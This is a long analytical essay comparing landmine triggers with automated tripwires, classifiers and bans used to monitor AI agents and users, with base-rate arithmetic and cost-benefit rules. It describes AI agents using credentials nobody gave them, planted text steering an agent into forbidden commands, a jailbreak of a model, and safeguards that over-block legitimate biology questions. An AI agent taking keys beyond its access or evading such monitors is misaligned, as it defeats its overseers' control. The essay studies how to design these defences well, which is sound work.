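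Mines and booby traps caused about 4% of American combat deaths in Korea, and 11% of the deaths and 15% of the wounds in Vietnam between 1965 and mid-1970, according to *Medical Support of the U.S. Army in Vietnam* (1973) by Spurgeon Neel, a US Army doctor and general. These figures do not separate enemy mines from American ones. *In Its Own Words* (1997), a Human Rights Watch report, uses Army archives to examine the role of American mines. In Korea, retreating American units left behind minefields they had not properly recorded, which endangered the troops who later fought their way back over the same ground. In Vietnam, the Army estimated that about 90% of the mines and booby traps used against its men were American-made or contained American parts. The Viet Cong had stolen them, dug them up or built them from unexploded American shells.

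In Vietnam, guerrillas used the Australian army's own mines against it. In 1967 its task force in Phuoc Tuy province laid a minefield about 11 kilometres long, from the town of Dat Do to the sea, to cut the Viet Cong off from the villages that fed them. It contained more than 20,000 American M16 mines, which spring into the air before exploding. South Vietnamese troops were supposed to guard the minefield but mostly did not. Local guerrillas taught themselves to lift the mines, even those with a grenade underneath to kill anyone who tried, and laid thousands of them again where the Australians patrolled. The stolen mines killed dozens of soldiers, and the Australians eventually had to clear what was left of the minefield (Greg Lockhart, *The Minefield*, 2007).

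When an Australian stepped on a relaid M16, the mine hit the kind of person its new owner intended to hit, so this was not a false trigger in the usual sense. Anyone who takes an unguarded weapon can use it, and the Australians had left a large number of mines unguarded.

The 1991 Gulf War offers much less evidence that mines harm the side that laid them. The Government Accountability Office, in *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002), found that mines had caused 81 of the 1,364 American casualties, or 6%. Military records did not confirm that an American mine had caused any of the 81, though in many cases nobody had established whose mine it was. Even so, some American commanders were reluctant to use their own scatterable mines because they feared the mines might hit friendly troops or block their advance.

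### Land that nobody dares to use

Mines also do harm without exploding. People stop ploughing fields and driving on roads that they believe are mined. MAG describes communities cut off from farmland, water and healthcare, and families who cannot go back to rebuild their homes. Casualty counts omit this harm, and they can be lowest where people are most afraid, because villagers who have abandoned their fields have no accidents there.

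*Landmines and Spatial Development* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2018) measured some of this loss in Mozambique, where clearance teams worked from the end of the civil war in 1992 until the government declared the country free of known minefields in 2015. The paper matched clearance records to satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity. Places grew brighter after clearance. The gains were largest where teams had opened roads, railways and market towns, and they reached places that had never had a mine, because those places could trade again. Clearance teams did not choose their sites at random, so this was not an experiment, but the pattern is hard to explain if mines affect only the people they injure.

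People fear mines across more land than is actually mined. Ukraine's government at one stage listed about 174,000 square kilometres, more than a quarter of the country, as possibly contaminated. By 2025 it had taken over 30,000 of those off the list, mostly through surveys. Surveyors also find mined land that nobody had known about. Such discoveries increased the known contaminated area in seven member states of the Mine Ban Treaty in 2024, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025).

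Automated bans probably cause similar hidden harm. A biologist who stops asking an AI model legitimate questions, for fear of losing their account, never sets off a tripwire or files an appeal.

### What armies get in return

The Pentagon stresses that anti-personnel mines slow and steer attackers. Soldiers say the mines also alert them to night attacks and stop enemy engineers from walking up to anti-vehicle mines and removing them by hand.

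The ICRC's 1996 study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, is still the main attempt to test these claims against history. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had worked on mine clearance for the United Nations, studied published accounts of the 26 conflicts, and a group of officers met in Geneva to review his findings. They found no case in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome of a war. The mines had some tactical value, but guarding a minefield properly took so many soldiers that it saved little manpower, and the Dat Do barrier failed because it lacked those guards.

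The study has weaknesses. The ICRC was already campaigning for a ban when it commissioned the work. Military historians rarely write about anti-personnel mines separately from anti-vehicle ones, so the evidence was thin, and the conclusions rest on the officers' judgement rather than on measurement. Deciding a war is also a test that few single weapons pass, and an army might reasonably want a mine that only saves a platoon. Even so, Droege and Brehm relied on the study when they made the ICRC's case again in 2025.

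Some mined barriers have worked. In 1957 France built the Morice Line along Algeria's border with Tunisia to keep out independence fighters based there. It combined an electric fence with minefields and artillery, and within about a year it had made crossing so deadly that few fighters got through. But the mines were one part of a system that also required about 80,000 troops, and France still left Algeria in 1962. Algeria announced in December 2016 that it had finished clearing its mines.

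In a smaller example from the Falklands in 1982, British paratroopers were creeping up Mount Longdon in the dark when a corporal stepped on an Argentine anti-personnel mine. The explosion woke the defenders and ended the surprise, though the British had taken the hill by morning. The mine maimed the corporal, but almost all of its military value came from the noise, which an alarm would have provided just as well.

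The strongest recent evidence that minefields work comes from the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, interviewed Ukrainian soldiers for *Stormbreak* (2023). Russian doctrine called for minefields 120 metres deep, roughly the depth Ukraine's equipment could clear, but the Russians laid some up to 500 metres deep. At Novodarivka, Ukrainian vehicles came under tank fire while moving up narrow cleared lanes, and those that turned off to escape ran onto mines.

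Those were anti-vehicle mines, but anti-personnel mines mattered more in what came next. After losing many vehicles, Ukrainian units sent small groups forward on foot, with engineers clearing a path by hand, and these men met tripwires and small scattered blast mines. Anti-personnel mines thus made attacking on foot slow and dangerous as well. This military benefit counts against the view of Raymond Johansen, the head of the aid group Norwegian People's Aid. He said in a report by the news agency NTB, carried by Teknisk Ukeblad, that the mines have very limited use in modern war and hit almost only civilians.

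The anti-personnel mines may have added little benefit. Russian drones and artillery covered the same ground, so an engineer kneeling over an anti-vehicle mine was in great danger with or without an anti-personnel mine beside it. Poland still wants anti-personnel mines and, according to Norwegian People's Aid, plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from its own manufacturers.

### Why deterrence is hard to count

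Defenders of landmines can fairly object that this evidence misses much of the benefit of mines, because a minefield is most useful when it keeps everyone out. If a battalion takes another road or a general decides against an invasion because of mines, there are no casualties and usually no document, while every child who loses a foot may appear in a hospital register. A tally of known harm against known benefit will therefore always somewhat understate the value of mines.

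The Gulf War shows how little evidence there can be of what mines achieve. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines in 1991. Eleven years later, the Pentagon could offer the Government Accountability Office no evidence that they had killed an enemy, destroyed a vehicle or restricted Iraqi movements. The mines may still have had such effects, for instance by discouraging Iraqi units from moving at all.

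The border between the two Koreas has the same problem on a larger scale. It is among the most heavily mined places in the world, and North Korea has not invaded since 1953. But South Korea also has a large modern army, American troops stationed there and an American promise to fight. Any of these might have been enough to prevent an invasion, and we cannot observe what would have happened without the mines.

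None of this justifies an army in assuming that the unseen benefit is large. The unseen harm is of the same kind, because a minefield that keeps a battalion out of a valley also keeps out the people who farm it, and they stay away long after the battalion has gone home.

A general cannot mine a random half of a border and compare attacks on the two halves, but a software engineer can run a similar test by having a new rule block traffic on some machines and only raise an alarm on others, then comparing the damage. Even that comparison would miss attackers who heard about the rule and looked for an easier victim.

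## Choosing what the trigger responds to

No sensor measures hostility, so the designer has to pick something measurable that usually accompanies a threat. A mine can register weight, heat or sound, and a security program can read files, log-in times or commands. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, examined this choice in *Target profiles*, a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes.

Moyes sorts weapons by what their users specify. A gunner specifies a place and a time, while a soldier who lays a mine specifies only a kind of thing, which is described by the mine's target profile. For a common anti-personnel mine, the profile is "weight greater than 10kg".

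A target profile covers the things the user wants to hit and everything else that produces the same reading. A profile of anything over 10 kg covers enemy soldiers, but also farmers, goats and carts. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that attacks hot vehicle engines. A commander may want it to hit armoured vehicles, but the chance of hitting one depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. Testing the weapon only on armoured vehicles would not reveal this. Moyes therefore wants testers to find out what else fits the profile and to tell the commander.

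Software engineers can make the same mistake. If they test a blocking rule only on recordings of past attacks, they learn how many attacks it stops but not what else it will stop.

### Weight as a stand-in for a soldier or a tank

Weight is a very poor way to identify a soldier, and it is a less reliable way to identify a tank than the tank's tens of tonnes suggest. A mine measures only the force on its own pressure plate, and a tank spreads its weight over long tracks.

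In March 2001 the ICRC invited weapons experts to Geneva to discuss anti-vehicle mines that a person might set off. Its *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) notes that some of these mines fired at 50 kg or less, and some at only 10 kg. Several experts wanted a minimum of 150 kg. One calculation started from the lightest military target, a dispatch rider on a motorbike, who would weigh 175 to 225 kg with the bike. Others objected that a minimum would encourage armies to build vehicles that press more lightly on the ground. The Rhodesian "Pookie", a mine-detecting vehicle, had got that pressure down to 2.5 kg. The reply was that no army was likely to rebuild its whole fleet to get under the minimum.

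A minimum of 150 kg would not reliably exclude people, either. The experts had been thinking of a person's weight, but the mine responds to force. The campaign group Landmine Action worked with Loughborough University to measure the force people exert on the ground as they move. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) reports that somebody running, skipping or climbing down from a truck can exert far more than the equivalent of 150 kg.

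Adding a second condition to a trigger helps prevent accidental activation. One mine that the experts discussed needs 150 to 200 kg spread across 300 millimetres of its fuse, so a heel pressing hard on one spot is less likely to set it off.

Civilian vehicles also set off many anti-vehicle mines. *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2018* (Hofmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2019) covers 199 reported incidents that involved, or probably involved, anti-vehicle mines. Of the 118 vehicles of known type, 55 were civilian and another five belonged to aid organisations. Civilians made up 53% of the casualties whose status was known. Nearly a third of the incident reports came from the media, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that weight is a poor way to identify military vehicles on a road that civilians use.

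A sensor's rating also depends on which mistakes the assessor counts. In *Sensitive Fuses for Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2003), the Delegation of Germany ranked eleven kinds of trigger and put magnetic sensors among those that "seem to be reasonably risk-free", although the same table warns of a continuing high risk to civilian vehicles. The sensors were low-risk only for people on foot, who carry too little metal to set them off.

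### Would more sensors make a mine more discriminating?

The German PARM is an anti-vehicle mine that stands on a tripod beside a road and fires an armour-piercing warhead into the side of a passing tank. A thin fibre-optic cable lies across the road, and the mine measures the light travelling through it. When a heavy vehicle squeezes the cable, the light dims and the mine fires. *An Ethical Mine Field?* (Sauer, 2024) says that a car can cross the cable safely.

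The experts at the 2001 meeting were less confident about fibre-optic cables. They thought a person could easily set one off and advised against using it as a mine's only trigger. Germany disagreed two years later and listed the cables among the sensors that seemed to need no second sensor. But it also noted in its paper that the force on the cable depends on the shape of whatever presses on it and on the ground underneath. Sauer gives the example of a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre, which could press hard enough on one point of the cable to fire the mine.

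Sauer, who researches military AI at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, argues that extra sensors would make such mistakes rarer. He imagines a new PARM built to attack the Russian T-72 tank. A heat-sensitive camera would check the vehicle's outline, tracks and turret, and software trained on examples would compare its heat and exhaust with those of a T-72. A microphone would check the engine noise, and the cable would still check the weight. The mine would fire only if every reading matched a T-72. Soldiers could also switch it off remotely, which they cannot do with the old model.

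He has argued elsewhere that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. Here he replies that a better sensor takes no decision away from a soldier, because anti-tank mines already select their own targets, legally and with much cruder sensors.

Part of the idea is on its way to production. Janes (2023) reported plans for a new generation of the mine with infrared, radar, seismic or acoustic sensors, or a combination of them.

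Sauer raises several difficulties himself:

- Somebody has to decide how reliable the mine must be before an army can use it. Software that learns from examples gives probabilities, and Sauer asks whether one false trigger in a million would be acceptable, or whether the standard should be one in ten million.
- An enemy could tamper with the training data or fool the sensors. A mine that relied on a camera alone might fire at a minivan that somebody had altered to look like a tank to the software. Sauer suggests keeping the old cable as a check that is harder to fool.
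- The radio link could fail. Soldiers would then be unable to switch the mine off, and Sauer asks whether it should disable itself when that happens. If it did, an enemy who jammed the signal could clear the minefield without touching it.

He leaves these questions to each army and still concludes that the new mine would be better than the old one. This is persuasive as a comparison between two mines on the same road, because a truck with a pebble in its tyre does not look or sound like a T-72 tank.

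But the benefit depends on how the designer combines the sensors. Sauer's mine fires only when every sensor detects a target, which reduces false triggers but increases missed threats. If four sensors each detected 95% of tanks, and their mistakes were unrelated, the mine would fire at only 81% of them. A designer can instead let any single sensor fire the mine, which reduces missed threats but increases false triggers. Fenix Insight's *PTM-3 with Additional Sensors* (2025) describes Russian-designed anti-vehicle mines in Ukraine with added motion, magnetic and light sensors. Drones drop them wrapped in camouflage sheets. The added sensors make the mines dangerous to more people, since anyone who lifts the sheet exposes the mine to light, which sets it off.

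Adding sensors also cannot make up for information that the profile leaves out. Ukraine's army drives T-72s too, so a mine that recognised a T-72 perfectly would still fire on either side's tanks.

Article 36 also worries that commanders who trust a weapon to spare civilians may use it in places where they would never have laid an older mine, which could leave civilians worse off despite the better sensor. Users could likewise end up worse off if a company improves a classifier and then lets it ban people it previously only flagged.

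### Triggers that fire on the people who clear them

Armies fit some anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices so that the enemy cannot simply pick them up. Human Rights Watch describes one kind that works like a mousetrap, firing when somebody lifts a weight as small as 2.25 kg off it. Another contains a caged metal ball that rolls and completes an electrical circuit when the mine moves.

*Amended Protocol II* (UNMAS, 1996) defines anti-handling devices as ones that activate "when an attempt is made to tamper with the mine". When governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo the next year, Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb". Norway wanted "intentionally" added before "disturb", so that a mine that exploded at an innocent touch would not qualify for the exemption for anti-handling devices. Britain agreed after considering it for a day, and the final text, also published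 by UNMAS, includes the word.

No anti-handling device measures intention. The ball rolls when the mine tilts, whether an enemy engineer is lifting it or a child has tripped over it. The experts at the 2001 meeting could not recommend a design that would stop the engineer without harming the child. France argued that nobody could remove one of its buried mines by accident, which is reasonable but does not apply to mines that aircraft or artillery scatter on the surface.

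A device that could detect whether someone meant to disturb a mine would still kill deminers, because they disturb mines on purpose. It would also keep protecting the mine after the war, when everyone wants it removed.

A second rule in the 1996 Protocol addresses part of this problem by prohibiting any mechanism "specifically designed" to detonate a mine when somebody uses a commonly available mine detector nearby in the normal way. Many detectors create a magnetic field, which can set off a magnetic mine. Paul Heslop, who heads the UN's mine-clearance work in Ukraine, warned in UN News (2026) that the equipment deminers use to find a mine "may actually activate the mine".

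The rule covers only mines designed to react to detectors, so a mine that does so by accident does not break it. The Netherlands applied a stricter test to the DM-31, a magnetic anti-vehicle mine that some people suspected of exploding when a detector passed over it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005), the Dutch government disposed of 10,000 as surplus and said it would not use the rest without an assurance that detectors could not set them off. The Dutch test is better for deminers, because an accidental explosion is just as deadly as an intended one.

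In computer security, the equivalent of deminers are incident responders, who investigate break-ins and remove intruders. They often act like intruders, logging in at night with administrator privileges, copying whole disks, running programs that nobody else in the company uses and disabling accounts. A tripwire that isolates any machine showing such activity can therefore cut off a responder halfway through the repair and leave the intruder active elsewhere in the network.

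Security testers have the same problem. Companies hire them to imitate attackers, and an AI company may ask them to try to get dangerous answers out of its model. Their requests look just like misuse because they are meant to. If an automatic ban locks them out, the company loses the people most likely to find its weaknesses.

The Dutch test carries over well. Before a team lets a tripwire block or ban anything, it can set the tripwire to only raise alarms and see what sets it off while responders and testers use their ordinary tools. Exempting those people permanently would be a mistake, because an intruder who stole a responder's password would be exempt too. It is safer to grant an exemption for a single investigation, limit it to named accounts and machines, and keep recording what those accounts do. Someone must also be able to grant it when the network is partly down, since responders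 are most likely to need it then.

### Stand-ins used in AI security

Designers of digital tripwires can choose from more measurements than mine designers can. Four are common around AI systems, and each is prone to different false alarms.

| Stand-in | What it measures | Innocent events that match | Threats that do not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack signature | Resemblance to an earlier attack | A security report quoting malicious code; an administrator using a tool that intruders also use | A new or rewritten attack |
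| Unusual behaviour | Difference from recorded habits | A business trip; year-end accounts; emergency repairs | An intruder who keeps to the user's habits |
| Classifier score | Resemblance to harmful training examples | A nurse asking about fatal doses; an agent deleting a disposable test database | A reworded request, or a harmful task split into ordinary steps |
| Decoy credential | Use of a password or key that nobody needs | A security test; a curious employee; a program that tries every key it finds | An intruder who never touches the decoy |

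A signature is the easiest of the four to inspect. An engineer can read it, search the company's own files for matches and see in advance much of what it would block. Antivirus companies have agreed that their products will report a harmless file, the EICAR test file, as a virus so that customers can check that the alarm works. But a signature describes only attacks that somebody has already seen, and attackers can now use AI to rewrite their code with little effort.

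Behaviour rules can catch new attacks, but they flag anything unusual, including the response to an emergency. Suppose a fire destroys a company's main office. Within hours, hundreds of staff log in from home, and engineers copy enormous amounts of data to another site. Nearly all of this looks suspicious compared with an ordinary week. A rule that suspends accounts for unusual activity is therefore most likely to lock people out when the company urgently needs them to have access.

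A classifier can use more context than a fixed rule. The one in Claude Code receives the user's messages, so it can consider whether the user asked for a deletion, but it has no access to a meeting where a colleague said the database was only a copy. Classifiers are also hard to inspect. Article 36 points out that when a machine-learned profile produces a false positive, the object may not resemble the real target in any way a person could see. An engineer therefore can't list a classifier's false positives by reading it, as they could with a signature, and has to look for them by testing the classifier on a lot of ordinary work.

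Moyes suggests that weapons should not use profiles their commanders cannot understand. That rule would be too strict for a classifier that only makes a programming agent try another command. It is much more reasonable when the response is to cut off a hospital's access to a model, because someone then has to predict who else will lose access.

Exempting listed users from a tripwire helps those users, but it can put everyone else under suspicion. Moyes raises a similar objection to a weapon that holds its fire when it recognises an ambulance. He argues that it makes civilians responsible for being recognisable, although the law presumes that people are civilians unless there is evidence otherwise. If an AI company exempts verified biologists from its biology filters, it should not treat a missing verification as a sign of bad intent, because a student at a small college who has never heard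 of the scheme is no more dangerous than before.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or access key that a defender leaves where an intruder is likely to look. No employee or program needs it for any real task, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Defenders have long used other kinds of decoy in computer security. In 1987 the astronomer Clifford Stoll invented files about missile defence while tracking an intruder through the computers of a Berkeley laboratory. The intruder spent long enough copying them for technicians to trace the connection to Germany.

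Decoys usually produce far fewer false triggers than the other stand-ins because the defender has removed nearly every innocent reason to touch them. Almost anyone who walks down a path is heavy enough to set off a mine that triggers at 10 kg, but very few people will ever try to use a secret key that does nothing.

A booby-trap goes off when somebody disturbs an apparently harmless object. The 1996 Protocol forbids attaching booby-traps to toys, food or medical supplies, among other things, all of which people have good reason to pick up. A badly placed decoy has a similar fault, because people with no bad intent have reason to use it. If an administrator leaves a decoy key in a shared folder under the name "emergency backup", a helpful colleague may well try it during an outage.

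AI agents make this kind of accident more likely. An agent that cannot log in to a database may, without any hostile purpose, search nearby files for another key and use the first one it finds, which could be a decoy. That is a false trigger if the company planted the decoy to catch outside intruders, but not if it wanted to know when its agents use keys that nobody gave them.

In either case, a sensible first response is to raise an alarm and disable the session that used the key. The alarm is good evidence that somebody or something used the key, but it does not identify who was responsible, and the account involved may belong to an employee whose laptop has been hijacked. Decoys also miss many intruders, because someone who already has a working password may never look for another. A decoy that hasn't been triggered is therefore weak evidence that the network is safe.

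### Defences set off on purpose

The false triggers described so far were accidental, but an attacker who knows what a tripwire responds to can also set it off deliberately and use its response to cause damage.

Account lockout is the standard example. To stop criminals from guessing passwords, many systems lock an account after several failed log-ins, which are used as the sign that a criminal is guessing. But anyone who knows or can guess a username can enter wrong passwords, so a stranger with no chance of getting into an account can still lock its owner out. A bidder in an online auction could lock out a rival just before the close. An attacker who has broken in elsewhere could lock out the administrators who might stop him.

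Mass lockouts also happen by accident. The Conficker worm, which spread widely in late 2008 and 2009, tried lists of common passwords as it moved through office networks. In some organisations, the wrong guesses locked many staff out of their accounts, including on machines the worm had not infected.

Mines are partly protected from this sort of abuse because an enemy who steps on a pressure mine to set it off loses a leg, although engineers can set mines off from a distance to clear them. Sauer's altered minivan is closer to the digital problem, since the enemy would choose the victim and stay out of danger. With account lockout, the attacker has that advantage from the start, because wrong passwords lock out the account's owner no matter where they come from.

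The harm can also fall on a third party. If a company automatically blocks any network address that seems to be attacking it, an attacker can forge a customer's address and get that customer blocked. Someone might plant text in a shared document that leads another person's AI agent to attempt forbidden commands, and a rule that counts refused commands would then stop the agent or suspend its owner. A trigger that shuts down a whole model would be a more tempting target, because one convincing false alarm could cut off every user.

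Defenders can make lockout much harder to abuse by changing the response. A short delay after each wrong password slows guessing but holds up the real owner for only a few seconds. A system can also restrict the device or connection making the guesses without blocking the owner's usual laptop, though this works less well when the guesses come from thousands of hijacked machines. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, makes a guessed password much less useful and so reduces the need for a lockout.

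A designer comparing signals for a tripwire should ask who can produce each one and how much effort or risk that takes. Strangers can easily generate failed log-ins, suspicious text and junk traffic. They can use a decoy key only after finding it, which usually means they have already got in somewhere they should not be. If strangers can easily produce a signal and the response would affect someone else, it is safer for that signal to raise an alarm or slow things down than to lock anyone out.

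## Working out how often the trigger will be wrong

Even a trigger that strangers cannot easily set off will sometimes fire on harmless events. A designer can work out the trigger's precision, which is the share of its firings caused by real threats, from the false positive rate, the base rate and the detection rate. The base rate is the share of events reaching the sensor that are real threats, and the detection rate is the share of real threats that set the trigger off. If real threats are rare, precision can be very low even when the trigger rarely makes a mistake.

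### A fleet of 2,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 2,000 AI agents that together take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. An automated tripwire checks every action and halts the agent if the action looks dangerous. It catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones.

On an average day the tripwire correctly halts 9 agents. It also wrongly triggers on 0.1% of the agents' 999,990 harmless actions, or about 1,000 times. So 9 of the company's roughly 1,009 daily halts are correct, a precision of 0.9%.

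With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of all events that are threats the trigger catches. The bottom line adds the share that are false triggers. When b is tiny, the false triggers dominate, and a better detection rate barely helps. If the tripwire caught all 10 dangerous actions, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. Lowering the false positive rate does far more:

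| False positive rate | Correct halts a day | Wrong halts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 9 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The tripwire judges 99.9% of actions correctly, but judging every action harmless, as a company with no tripwire in effect does, would be correct for 99.999% of them.

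The figure of 10 in a million is invented, and real base rates are hard to find. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the monitor, and none reached the highest level. That is fewer than one session in 10,000, but this rate includes false alerts and leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

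### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

Axelsson brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He first illustrates the fallacy, which is failing to account for how rare a condition is, with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so numerous that their false positives far outnumber the true ones.

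Axelsson then imagined an office network with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so he divided the day into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

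He concluded that a detector for such a network needed a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. In the published tests he compared, the detectors that looked for unusual behaviour missed that standard by a factor of ten or more, while the best signature detector came close. His frequencies were assumptions, as he acknowledged, and a busier or more heavily attacked network would give different results. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument and found that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

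Axelsson worried that people monitoring a screen would stop believing its alarms. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that this happens well before half the warnings are false. An automated tripwire has no operator who might ignore a warning, so in the fleet example each of the 1,000 daily false alarms halts an agent.

### The same calculation for a mine

A pressure mine fires on everyone who steps on it, so its detection rate and its false positive rate are both 100%. With d and f equal to 1, the formula reduces to b, so the mine's precision is the share of enemy soldiers among the people who pass.

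If 60 soldiers and 40 farmers use a path, a mine under it has a precision of 60%. When the war ends and the soldiers go home, its precision falls to zero, even though the mine hasn't changed. An expiry date can therefore prevent false triggers without improving the sensor. Armies that defend the use of mines also emphasize where they lay them, because choosing the place is their only way to raise the base rate, which is the share of people on the path who are soldiers.

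The mine on the path has far higher precision than the tripwire in the agent fleet, even though the tripwire is much better at distinguishing threats from harmless events. Dividing the detection rate by the false positive rate measures that ability separately from how common threats are. The tripwire is 900 times as likely to fire on a dangerous action as on a harmless one. The mine's ratio is 1, so its firing gives no information about who stepped on it. A vendor who advertises high precision may have a good sensor, or may have tested it where threats were common. On a test set that was half dangerous actions, the fleet's tripwire would have a precision of 99.9%.

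### Adding a second check

The company could halt an agent only when two checks both flag its action. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Together they catch 90% of 90%, or 81%, of dangerous actions, about 8 a day. They wrongly halt 0.1% of 0.1% of harmless actions, or 1 in a million, about 1 a day. Precision rises from 0.9% to 89%, but roughly one more dangerous action gets through each day.

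Nearly all of that gain depends on the two checks raising false alarms independently. If the second check repeated one in ten of the first check's false alarms, 100 wrong halts a day would remain and precision would be about 7%. If it repeated half of them, precision would be under 2%.

Two classifiers often share errors because their developers trained them on similar examples or gave them the same incomplete information. For instance, a second classifier would have no more information than the first about what colleagues agreed in a meeting. The two stages of Claude Code's classifier receive identical input apart from the final instruction, according to Anthropic. The slower stage removed about 95% of the fast stage's false alarms. That twentyfold reduction is large, but much smaller than the thousandfold one in the example.

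Checks that work from different evidence should do better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop people from using its models to get help with weapons of mass destruction. The first check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The second is a separate language model that reads the conversation. The two checks' scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate models, and combining the checks stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation on attempted misuse, so their result is evidence that the two checks miss different attacks. It doesn't show whether they also raise false alarms on different harmless questions.

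### The chance of at least one false trigger

For some responses the number that matters is the chance of any false trigger at all. If each harmless event has a probability p of setting the trigger off, and n such events occur independently, the chance of at least one false trigger is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each agent in the fleet takes 500 actions a day. With p at 0.1%, it has a 39% chance of being wrongly halted at least once a day, so nearly 800 of the 2,000 agents will be wrongly halted on a typical day.

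Sauer left open whether an army could accept one false trigger in a million from his improved anti-tank mine, and the formula partly answers this. On a road that 1,000 civilian vehicles use every day, a mine with that error rate has a 31% chance of hitting one of them within a year. At one in ten million, the chance is about 4%.

Suppose a single positive reading shuts down the whole fleet. At one false positive per million actions, the company would have a 63% chance of a needless shutdown every day. Keeping the chance below 1% a year would require a rate of about one false positive per 36 billion actions. No ordinary test could confirm a rate that low, because the company would have to watch the fleet for about 300 years without a false trigger to be reasonably sure.

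False triggers in software are often not independent, since one bad update can make a rule fire on thousands of machines in the same minute. For a given average rate, this clustering means false triggers happen on fewer occasions than the formula implies but do much more damage each time.

### When a trigger that is usually wrong should still fire

A precision of 0.9% sounds hopeless, but whether it is depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let H be the harm that the response averts when the threat is real, and C the harm it does when the threat is not. If the probability of a real threat is p, firing averts p × H on average and does (1 − p) × C. Firing is worthwhile when the first is larger, which happens when:

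p > C / (C + H)

If H and C are equal, the trigger should fire only when a threat is more likely than not. If H is nine times C, a 10% chance is enough. The agent fleet has 9 correct halts for every 1,000 wrong ones, so H must be at least about 111 times C to justify the halts.

Many real cases pass that test. If a wrong halt wastes $2 of computing and attention, a correct one needs to prevent only $222 of damage, and deleting a live customer database would cost far more. If a wrong halt ruins an overnight job worth $5,000, a correct one has to prevent $555,000 of damage. The designer can often do more to lower C than to lower the error rates. Anthropic keeps C low in Claude Code by letting a blocked agent retry instead of ending its session.

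*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, points out that acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

A trigger's average precision can be high enough even when many of its firings aren't worthwhile. Most classifiers produce a score, and the designer chooses the threshold at which the trigger fires. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring halts in the fleet include 8 of the 9 real threats. H needs to be only about 12 times C to justify those halts. The other 909 halts catch only one threat, so H must be over 900 times C to justify them. If the true ratio is 200, the trigger as a whole is worthwhile, but the company would do better to raise the threshold, even though it would then miss the ninth threat.

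Both harms have to include the harm to everyone affected. A company that wrongly bans a customer loses a subscription, but the customer may lose the tool their business depends on. If the company counts only its own loss, it will set C too low and ban too many people. A response can also pass the test and still be unlawful, as the Brineys' use of a shotgun was.

### If the harm could be catastrophic

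One objection to this rule is that nobody can put a number on H for a threat like a biological weapon. If H might be enormous, C / (C + H) is close to zero, and almost any suspicion justifies a block.

Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that most people asking them had legitimate reasons, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). For computer security, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

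A designer who is unsure of H can still use the rule by calculating the value of H at which blocking breaks even. Suppose one blocked biology question in 100 million comes from somebody who could use the answer to build a weapon, and a false block costs its user the equivalent of $1. Blocking is then worthwhile if a correct block averts more than $100 million of harm on average. If an attack would do $10 trillion of damage, a correct block only has to reduce the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can identify the figure they think is wrong.

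H is also only the harm that the block averts, which may be much smaller than the harm of the catastrophe. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to write code that exploited a software flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Blocking the request in Fable 5 alone would therefore have averted very little harm. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that stops the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted more false alarms during ordinary coding. It had a separate, strong reason to do so, because the US government had responded to Amazon's report with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone.

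Treating H as unlimited creates a worse problem, because the rule then approves a trigger that blocks every question. But a blocked question might have come from somebody working on a vaccine, so blocking it could also lead to enormous harm. If remote possibilities of such harm count in H, they have to count in C too.

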